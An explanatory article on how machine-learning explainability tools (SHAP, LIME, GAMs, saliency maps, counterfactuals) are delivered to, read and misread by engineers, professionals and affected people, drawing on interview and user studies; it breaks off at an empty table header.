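# Why explainability tools go unused or are misused by the people they are meant for

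## What explainability tools show, and to whom

An explainability tool is software that produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave an output, or of how the model behaves in general. Lenders, hospitals, payment companies and public agencies use such models to score loan applications, estimate medical risks, flag suspicious payments and sort calls about children. Developers build explainability tools because the people who act on these outputs, and the people the outputs concern, usually cannot see how the model reached them. Researchers have published dozens of methods but have studied the intended users far less. When they have studied users, they have often found that the users never receive the explanation, ignore it, misread it, trust it too much, or understand it but decide no better.

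A predictive model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an estimate. A lender's model might take an applicant's income and years in the current job and return a probability of approval. A training program adjusts the function's internal numbers, which may run into the millions, until its estimates fit a large set of past cases. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a small model can serve as its own explanation. To explain a large one, someone has to compute a simpler approximation of it after training, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

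Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation covers the whole model, showing which inputs generally affect its outputs and in which direction. An input that matters a lot across all applicants may have had no effect on a particular applicant's score, so either kind of explanation is a poor guide to the other.

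### Feature attribution, with a worked example

The most widely used kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a number for how much it moved the prediction. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the change in the prediction is the winnings.

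Suppose a loan model uses two inputs, income and job tenure. For one applicant it gives an approval probability of 0.30 with neither input known, 0.50 with income only, 0.40 with tenure only and 0.80 with both. Together the inputs raise the probability by 0.50. Each input's share of that rise depends on which one is added first, so the Shapley rule averages its contribution over both orders.

| Order of entry | Income adds | Tenure adds | Total rise |
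|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then tenure | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Tenure, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With n inputs there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the orders, S is the set of inputs that come before i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The number of possible sets doubles with every added input, so SHAP software usually estimates the average from a sample. For models built from decision trees there is a fast exact method.

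Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the software fills the blank with values from other records and averages the predictions. The starting figure of 0.30 is therefore the model's average output over some comparison group. Another group would give different attributions, and even their signs can change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the model computes x₁ − x₂² and a person has x₂ = 4, so the second term lowers the score by 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the comparison group, the average of x₂² is 13 and the person's Shapley value for x₂ is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model and the person are the same in both cases, and a higher x₂ would lower the score in both.

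A loan officer who sees "income +0.30, tenure +0.20" could easily read too much into it. The figures don't show whether the model is right, because they are calculated to account for its output whether a score of 0.80 is correct or badly wrong. They are also averages that don't match any actual comparison. Income, for example, added either 0.20 or 0.40 here, never 0.30.

The figures also don't show that income causes anyone to repay. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists three misreadings from published applied papers: that an input caused the prediction, that one more unit of it would change the prediction by the attributed amount, and that a higher-ranked input matters more in the world. No standard method supports any of these readings without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a constructed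 example in which Shapley values make high carbohydrate intake count against a diabetes diagnosis, as if eating more carbohydrates protected against the disease.

The applicant can't tell from the figures what to do either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that, like SHAP, satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline. Linearity means that if the model merely adds up separate terms, each input gets the attribution its own term would get alone. For reasonably flexible models, such as ordinary neural networks, a person who sees only these attributions cannot count on beating a random guess about whether raising an input would raise the output. Even when an input's attribution is zero, the output may still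 be sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote clinical-trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models. It suggests checking an input's effect directly, by changing the input and running the model again.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes its attributions differently. It takes one case, makes many altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If a model labels a patient as having flu, the display might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue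 as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran one of the experiments that supported the case for such tools. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's highlighted patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift was large, but the conditions were favourable because the students had training and anybody would recognise the flaw once it was visible. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without the patches.

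### Readable models, saliency maps, examples and counterfactuals

Instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards, a developer can build one that people can read directly. A generalised additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed conversion, for instance from a probability to log odds. Each curve f depends on a single input, so the developer can plot it, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes, and the plots together are the model. There is no gap between explanation and model for an error to hide in.

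*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, extended with terms for some pairs of inputs, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its 56 terms showed a history of asthma lowering the risk, although doctors know that asthma should raise it. The likely reason was that asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the data did not record. The model was accurate on test data but would have been dangerous for asthma patients who had not yet been treated. Because the term was visible, an expert could set it to zero. However, a reader who doesn't know what an input means learns little from the curve showing its effect, and a large number of curves can overwhelm anyone.

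For images, the usual display is a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from the gradient, which measures how steeply the score for a label such as "dog" changes as each pixel changes. Such maps often look convincing, but that is weak evidence that they explain the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model or on the data it learned from. They compare these maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. One of their checks replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it does not explain what the model learned. Such a map may seem plausible to a human reader, but it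 lacks faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model computes.

Example-based explanations use cases instead of numbers or heat maps. The tool retrieves past cases that resemble the present one, the training cases that most influenced the model, or a few typical members of each class. People often reason from precedents, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites user studies in which people found similar cases more convincing than other formats. But the reader has to guess what makes the cases similar. Someone shown two objects that are both red and round may assume the model used the colour when it used the shape.

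A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that £45,000 would have secured it. The software finds this figure by searching for the smallest change that flips the decision. The lender can explain the refusal this way without disclosing how the model works, which the applicant does not need to know. But a refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering a varied set that takes into account what the applicant can change. Each explanation also holds only for the model as it was when it made the decision, with every other input unchanged.

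### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The people who might receive these explanations need them for different tasks. Researchers call these people stakeholders and classify them in various ways. The six groups below, with a bank as the example, cover most of those classifications.

| Stakeholder | In a bank | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Data scientist who builds the loan model | Finding faults and improving the model |
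| Manager | Head of lending | Keeping the system reliable and justifying its outputs to customers |
| Professional decision-maker | Loan officer | Deciding whether to follow this score in this case |
| Auditor | Internal risk reviewer | Testing the model for soundness, fairness and compliance |
| Regulator | Financial supervisor | Checking that the bank meets its legal duties |
| Person affected | Applicant | Understanding the decision, contesting it, or getting a different one next time |

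In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) also consider what each group already knows. Engineers know a lot about models but little about lending or medicine, while loan officers and doctors know a lot about their own field but little about models. Auditors know a fair amount about both, and patients and customers know little about either. Dhar and colleagues conclude that global explanations mostly suit engineers and auditors, while people dealing with a single case need local ones.

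No single explanation will serve everyone on the list. Regulators and auditors want formality and a record of accountability, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the trust managers hope to build. According to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), a lawyer representing someone harmed by a decision needs different information than the client does.

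The groupings are also looser than a table suggests. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. People in the same role may also need different things, as *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a medical decision tool. Doctor and patient both count as "end users", but the doctor has to reconcile the output with clinical expectations and defend a recommendation, while the patient has to decide whether to accept the treatment and perhaps explain it to the family. Suresh and colleagues found that many methods have no stated intended user, and so end up most understandable to the people who build them. According to interviews reported in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020),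 those builders are also the people who mostly receive the explanations.

### From delivery to a better decision

Between the software and any benefit to its user lie four steps.

1. The explanation reaches the person, on a screen, in a letter or in a report.
2. The person looks at it.
3. The person reads it correctly, taking from it what it supports and no more.
4. The person decides better than they would have without it.

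Success at one step is not evidence of success at the next. A loan officer may open every SHAP chart and mistake each bar for a cause. Another may read the charts correctly but approve the same loans as before, because the charts don't help her judge whether an applicant will repay. The wolf and husky experiment tested the third step and the students' trust in the classifier, but it did not test whether the explanations would help someone make a better decision in practice.

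Misuse means relying on a tool more than it warrants. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports misuse even among data scientists. Disuse means not using a tool that could help. Ignoring a useless explanation is not disuse, so low usage is weak evidence of disuse until someone has shown that the tool improves decisions. Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong.

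An explanation can make over-reliance worse. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research by Koehler, who found that people think a claim is more likely to be true simply because they were given an explanation for it. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment in which too much detail about how a model worked led people to accept its mistakes, apparently because the information overloaded them. So a tool can pass the first two steps and still leave its user worse off than having no tool.

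To find out whether an explanation helps its intended users, researchers have to test it with those users, on their real task and data, using the measure of success that matters in their work. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called this application-grounded evaluation. They distinguished it from tests that give lay volunteers simplified tasks and from mathematical checks that involve no people. Sarpong and Commey found that most evaluations of attribution methods are mathematical checks. Studies with real users remain rare and expensive, and they often have too few participants to detect a modest effect.

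## Who receives explanations inside organisations

In many organisations, explanations never leave the team that built the model, so they cannot improve anyone else's decisions. The main evidence comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations to find out who used explanations at work and what for.

The researchers ran two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explainability tools. Most of the findings come from the other set, which covered about thirty people from about twenty organisations. Half of these organisations were companies and half were universities or non-profits, and most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association that develops good practice for AI. About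 a third of these interviewees were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors, who talked about their consulting work for industry.

The data scientists without tools mostly wanted help with their own work. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether new cases had drifted from the training data. Those in finance also had to get every model past an internal audit. Some had customers in mind too. One company wanted to give reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

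Where organisations already used explanations, customers did not get them. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples.

| Field | What the model does | Kind of explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assesses risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Detects malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
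| Finance | Guides cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Labels posts as positive or negative | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Flags errors in Medicare applications | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Detects objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Quality-assurance engineers |

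An adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. Engineers averaged the size of this change over many test images to measure the model's robustness.

Five of the eight explanations went to engineers, three to professionals who act on the output, and none to the people the output concerns. The developer of the Medicare tool hoped to tell applicants how to correct their forms, but its engineers received the counterfactuals instead, and also used them to compare models for robustness. In all eight cases the organisation judged its explanations by a mathematical criterion, such as whether the attributions add up to the output. None of the criteria measured whether the loan officers or moderators did their jobs better.

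Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm, Organisation A, that produces Shapley values for lenders' credit models. Risk analysts review these explanations before a model is launched, to check whether it relies on the same inputs a person would. Loan officers have access to them, and customer-support staff could use them to tell an applicant, for example, that age, which the applicant cannot change, accounted for 55 per cent of a decision. But the lenders did not yet show the explanations to applicants.

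Engineers did not get every explanation they could have used. Dhar and colleagues recommend global explanations for engineers, but nobody in these interviews reported deploying one. Organisation B, which analyses video of drivers' faces, wanted to. Its engineers could study the heat maps for a single video to see why the model had wrongly detected a smile, but they had no way to summarise 100 million frames, because averaging pixel attributions from different pictures gives a meaningless result.

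Bhatt and colleagues write that most organisations used explanations only for their own engineers and scientists, but they don't give a count. Their sample included no borrowers, drivers or patients and leaned towards technical staff and executives, who are likely to know most about the explanations that technical staff receive.

### Why the explanations stayed with engineers

Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected, including that the explanations often disagreed with experts. Organisations generally expected explanations to match the judgement of experts such as loan officers and content moderators, and some had experts check an explanation before any user saw it. Organisation A found LIME's results unexpected and out of line with human intuition, and used Shapley values instead.

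Comparing an explanation with an expert's judgement is a weak test of whether the explanation is accurate. If the two disagree, either the explanation misdescribes the model or the model works differently from the expert, and nobody can tell which from the disagreement alone. Agreement is also weak evidence, because some saliency maps still look right after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers.

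Some of the disagreement came from the models, which pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Organisation B trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. People raise their cheeks when they smile, and the cheek model turned out to rely on the mouth. An engineer who discovers this knows what to fix. If the explanation for a loan refusal revealed something similar, the borrower would only have a strange reason for the refusal, and the lender would have to answer a complaint. Organisations are therefore reluctant to publish explanations that expose a model's oddities, even though this is what makes explanations useful for debugging.

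Computing time was a more practical obstacle. Organisation F, which explains insurance models, wanted to show customers which past drivers had most affected their own predicted risk. It used influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on case x would change if training case z counted for slightly more:

influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Organisation F's calculation used how steeply the model's error on a case changes with each of the model's parameters. It also used the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, which has a row and a column for every parameter, or a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Working with this matrix took too long for Organisation F to give customers an answer.

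When the organisation let the calculation finish, it was still disappointed with the result. Many of the most influential drivers were outliers, so different from everyone else that they affected the predictions for all drivers. A customer expecting to see drivers like herself would have been shown these outliers instead.

Counterfactuals appealed to organisations because customers find them easy to understand, but plausible ones are hard to compute. The nearest point at which a decision changes may describe someone who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Many tools make a crude approximation or use the closest real case that had the other outcome. Organisation C, which built the Medicare tool, used its training data to guide the search towards realistic cases and let experts limit what the software could change.

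Three organisations raised privacy concerns. Each explanation reveals a little about the model and its training data, and someone who collects enough of them may be able to copy the model or work out facts about the people in that data. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar worry about revealing too much, based on 2019 interviews with 30 people at a large technology company.

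Organisations also lacked a settled way of deciding why they wanted explanations, which Bhatt and colleagues count among the reasons explanations seldom went beyond engineers. Executives considered explanations necessary to satisfy the company's AI principles, and one research scientist said that higher-ups had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability. Sometimes explainability became a checkbox, which may help explain why some tools have no audience, since a company can tick the box by generating an explanation that nobody outside the team reads. The study itself doesn't link the checkbox to the withholding of explanations from users.

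Faster software would shorten the delay at Organisation F, but it would not establish what the explanations are for. Bhatt and colleagues therefore advise organisations to start by identifying who will receive the explanations, asking what those people need explained to understand, trust or contest the model's output, and finding out what they intend to do with the answer.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

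Some explanations pass between departments, and people usually rework them before passing them on. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. They sorted the people around a model into three roles. Model builders are the data scientists and engineers. Model breakers are the subject experts, product managers and auditors who test the model against what they know and tell the builders what is wrong. Model consumers are the doctors, bank staff and others who use the output, often in the same company. One person may have more than one role.

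The interviewees said that people inside organisations negotiate interpretability over many meetings and throughout a model's life. A data scientist in healthcare explained why she could not just rank 200 inputs and show doctors the top ten. The doctors told her they always looked at five things and wanted to see those with the prediction. She and the doctors needed several discussions to settle on a set of inputs that the doctors considered relevant and could act on, which took longer than a standard attribution chart would have but gave the doctors more of what they needed.

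In banks, the negotiation could start before there was a model to explain. Builders and auditors sometimes wrote a white paper together, setting out what each input meant and why using it would not break the law. One data scientist gave plots to the audit, legal and fair-lending staff who oversaw his work, so that they could make the case to their own superiors. As they came to trust him, they allowed his team more freedom in the kinds of models it used. These explanations affected the team's standing rather than any particular lending decision.

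Different parties may want different things from the same model. Bank representatives have an interest in granting loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. Auditors want to know that the model breaks no rules. One team avoided part of this problem by constraining its model so that a higher exam score could never lower the prediction. It could then promise this to users, who did not have to interpret a chart to benefit.

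Many of the builders had tried LIME or SHAP and felt uneasy about them, in one case because LIME gave very different results from run to run. They also had trouble judging what others did not know. A few implied that including an explanation reassured colleagues as a sign of due diligence, whether or not it explained a given decision. Bhatt and colleagues heard about a similar use of explanations as a checkbox. One interviewee worried that each group trusted a model because the others seemed to.

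Hong and colleagues' findings about doctors and loan staff are mostly second-hand, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Even on the builders' side, a physician who worked on hospital models still wanted a framework for finding out whether explanations drove decisions or improved them, and whether a model had solved the business problem.

### Interviews from 2023 to 2026

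More recent interviews suggest that developers' motives for seeking explanations have shifted towards users, while the delivery of explanations has changed much less. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on models that process text, ten in industry and five at universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Thirteen of them wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output, usually to users or clients. A data scientist at a consultancy said that medical clients were afraid to adopt a model without explanations, and that providing them overcame this reluctance.

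This can be consistent with the earlier finding that explanations mainly served debugging, because Bhatt and colleagues asked who received explanations, while Dhaini and colleagues asked why people worked on them. A developer may want to reassure a client but have no explanation the client can use, and 11 of the 15 said their methods did not meet their goals.

The experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues described familiar difficulties. Explanations that made sense to developers confused clients and project partners. Computing them still took too long for some live systems, and the usual attribution methods became impractical for large language models. They had no agreed way to evaluate the results. Engineers could also struggle to understand explanations themselves, a problem the earlier interviews had hardly touched. For example, an engineer may not know enough medicine to understand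 an explanation of a medical text, and may end up ignoring it. These views come from a small group, since only 14 of the 94 experts approached expressed interest.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* is an interview study of 14 practitioners at 11 companies. The interviewees often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but typically made a tailored explanation when other people needed one. They too had recurring trouble communicating with non-technical colleagues and clients. This fits the account of the healthcare data scientist and her doctors. The person who builds a model can use a standard tool's output, but someone has to do further work before it is useful to anyone else.

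People may want information about large language models that attribution tools do not provide. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues interviewed 71 people connected with ten private organisations, from developers and lawyers to end users. Fifty-three per cent mentioned wanting to know about design decisions, and 47 per cent about the system's rationale for an output. Only 20 per cent mentioned the need closest to feature attribution, which is for explanations that relate an output to the input and other information the model used.

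Several people who deployed the systems admitted that they did not know what harms the systems might cause, so they could not ask for the relevant information. Quality-assurance staff knew they needed information about customers to test for social bias, but their position in the supply chain gave them no access to it. Interviewees also said information was withheld to protect business secrets and customer confidentiality, and to avoid helping attackers.

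In the most recent interviews, for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) spoke to 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. Seven of the nine personalised the articles they recommended. None reported using an explainability algorithm for any purpose, although one interviewee thought that individual engineers "probably use everything" when debugging. Engineers described mostly manual methods, such as checking the recommendations for a few users or looking at what similar users had read.

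Three of the organisations had internal dashboards that showed editors how the recommender was behaving. At one, engineers used the dashboards to let editors spot unsuitable pairings of articles. That organisation's recommender had once linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected. Editors could act on what the dashboards showed by asking for a rule to prevent such pairings in future.

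Readers got very little explanation of the recommendations. One organisation had generic labels such as "based in the area", and a few interviewees hoped to add more once they had dealt with pressing work on data and infrastructure. Others doubted that readers cared. An engineer recalled only one enquiry in the recommender's first year, from a student. Someone at another organisation said that it discussed the idea about twice a year but saw no commercial advantage. Some feared that explanations would provoke complaints or overload the page, and a team that did not personalise its recommendations felt it had little to explain.

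The earlier picture still holds for end users, but less well for engineers. Engineers were the main audience for explainability tools in 2020, but those in these newsrooms mostly seemed to manage without them. The reasons for leaving out end users have also changed. The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied hoped to give end users explanations and described the obstacles, whereas several of the news engineers questioned whether there was any demand. Their scepticism may be reasonable for news, where a poor recommendation wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but it applies poorly to lending or medicine, where a wrong output can do serious harm and the law may require reasons.

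### How practitioners choose and check their methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed people with direct experience of explainability methods. Their main results cover 34 respondents who had used post-hoc methods, of whom 24 worked in academia and only six in industry. Each described a recent project and could name more than one intended audience. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners were named by 61.8 per cent, experts in other fields by 50 per cent and non-experts by 29.4 per cent. This audience is wider than the one found in the interviews, but it may differ from the audience the respondents actually reached.

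| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% |
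| | Did not check | 23.5% |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |
| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% |

With 34 respondents, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Eighteen people cited ease and ten cited rigorous backing. The most common check was comparison with expert knowledge, which has the weakness already described. Of the eight respondents who did not check, five expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs. An explanation accepted for that reason is unlikely to reveal that a model is doing something unexpected, which is the main reason for having one.

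Anyone choosing an explainability method would have had little evidence to guide them. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from six recent editions of the three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56 per cent tested faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a study with human users. Faithfulness tests can help an engineer decide whether to believe an explanation, but they do not show whether a loan officer can use it.

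A language model produced the count by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. Errors at that rate would hardly change the finding that most papers propose methods, but they could matter for the 11 per cent figure, which is about the same size as the error rate. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, between 19 and 20 per cent of papers had user studies. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but in all of these samples most machine-learning papers propose or analyse explanations without testing them on people.

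Despite these difficulties, most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly and 11 said it had helped moderately, together about three quarters. Only one said it had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They do not report how many people declined, so the effect on these results is unknown. They also point out that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misread, as Kaur and colleagues observed with data scientists.

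The wording of the question matters at least as much as the sample. Respondents rated how far the method had helped them achieve their own goals, most commonly understanding patterns in data, enhancing trust and debugging. There is no reason to dismiss the 26 people who said the tools helped, and a developer may well have found a bug with SHAP. But respondents who wanted to enhance trust could report success whether or not that trust was warranted, and the people who received the explanations did not rate them. The high score is compatible with 15 of the same 34 people complaining that they had trouble explaining the results to end users.

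Another nine respondents had used only models that people can read directly. All nine were satisfied, seven of them significantly, and six had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it. Seven had aimed their explanations at experts outside machine learning. Three still found it hard to explain the results to end users. Nine people are too few for a fair comparison, and they may have had problems that simple models could solve.

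## Data scientists using SHAP and GAMs

Data scientists receive more explanations than anyone else and ought to be the best at reading them. Kaur and colleagues tested how well data scientists could use explanations to find problems in a model by planting faults in a dataset, training models on it, and giving participants either SHAP or a GAM to examine the results. Most participants missed most of the faults but felt confident that they had understood the charts.

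To choose realistic faults, the researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. They described five common problems with data, and said it was hard to improve a model by studying a handful of its mistakes. The researchers built all six difficulties into an exercise based on the Adult Income dataset, which contains public records from the 1994 US census. The model uses details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

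One of the planted faults imitated careless handling of missing values, which analysts often replace with the average. The researchers changed the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Because they changed only high earners, the data then contained far too many well-paid people aged exactly 38. The models learned this pattern, and the plot of age against its effect on the prediction had a spike at 38. A bank using such a model would overestimate the incomes of 38-year-old applicants.

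### Eleven data scientists and six problems

The researchers watched eleven data scientists from the company work through the exercise. Six used a GAM built with the InterpretML package. The other five used the SHAP package to explain an opaque model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904. Each participant had a printed tutorial, a notebook containing the data, model and charts, and ten questions to answer, six of them about the problems.

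| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data out of date | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" appeared as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
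| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours were cut into bands at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A question asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems each, although the counts in the table give 2.6. The scoring was generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing a problem. The questions also contained hints about the two problems that most participants noticed, neither of which required spotting anything odd in a chart. The other four problems were faults in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases.

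On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Some noticed the spike at age 38 and explained it away. A GAM user who saw that this age had the largest positive effect on income commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This person gave the top confidence rating of 7.

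The SHAP user's check could not have exposed the fault. The model had correctly learned the pattern in the data, and SHAP had correctly described the model, so a test on the same data could only confirm the pattern. To find the fault, the user had to ask why 38-year-olds would earn so much more than people aged 37 or 39, and then look at the records.

Two participants lost patience with the tools. One said of the GAM charts, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and decided that the tool added little to what they could infer without it. Kaur and colleagues classify both cases as disuse. That seems a little harsh on the second participant, who had noticed a real defect in the charts that many others missed.

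### A survey with scrambled explanations

With only eleven participants, the researchers could not compare the two tools or find out how much people relied on what the charts showed, so they ran a survey with the same data, models and tools. They kept 197 usable responses from people with machine learning experience. Survey participants could not explore the data themselves, so they saw the results of commands that people in the first study had often run.

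The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GAM or SHAP charts, and to real or scrambled versions. In the scrambled versions, they rearranged the input names so that the least influential inputs appeared to be the most influential, and vice versa. Real GAM charts went to 49 people, scrambled GAM charts to 51, real SHAP charts to 51 and scrambled SHAP charts to 46. A person reading the charts critically should have found the scrambled ones strange.

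GAM users correctly answered more of the factual questions about the charts, such as which input ranked third, than SHAP users did. They were also more confident that they understood the charts and found the work less demanding. These differences held for both real and scrambled charts.

Scrambling the explanations lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, especially among GAM users. Kaur and colleagues found this reassuring because it meant participants were not responding to the mere presence of a chart. However, participants doubted the model when they should have doubted the explanations, since only the explanations had been made false. Scrambling made no significant difference to how reasonable they thought the explanations were.

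Scrambling the explanations also made no significant difference to participants' willingness to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not, 14.2 per cent were neutral and 18.3 per cent gave low ratings. With around fifty people in each group, the survey could have missed a small effect, but nonsensical explanations clearly did not cause a large drop. One participant who saw scrambled SHAP charts reasoned that a high income "makes actual sense" for an educated, married, white person in full-time work. Others relied on the model's performance figures and their own experience, and hardly used the explanations.

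A minority of the data scientists used the charts as the designers intended. One asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another saw that marital status was the strongest predictor and questioned whether a bank should approve loans to married people and refuse single ones. People with doubts like these tended to argue against deploying the model.

More experienced participants tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and some of the relationships were weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with finding the explanations reasonable and −0.27 with finding the model reasonable, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Experience did not guarantee that a participant would notice problems. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in age,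 while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and saw no red flags.

### Why people trusted charts they could not read

Data scientists trusted the tools partly because of their reputation. A SHAP user in the observation study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed there was a reason such a popular tool showed them. A tool's popularity is some evidence that it works as advertised, but not that the model it explains is sound.

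The charts themselves also impressed participants. One had never seen a tool display the workings of a model, and trusted it more because it seemed so transparent. Participants generally treated a chart as an answer to their question, when its value was in suggesting what to investigate next.

Many data scientists did not know what the numbers on the charts meant. Kaur and colleagues asked survey participants to describe the same axis in three kinds of chart. It showed the score an input contributed and was labelled "Score" for GAMs and "SHAP value" for SHAP.

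| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input's effect | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
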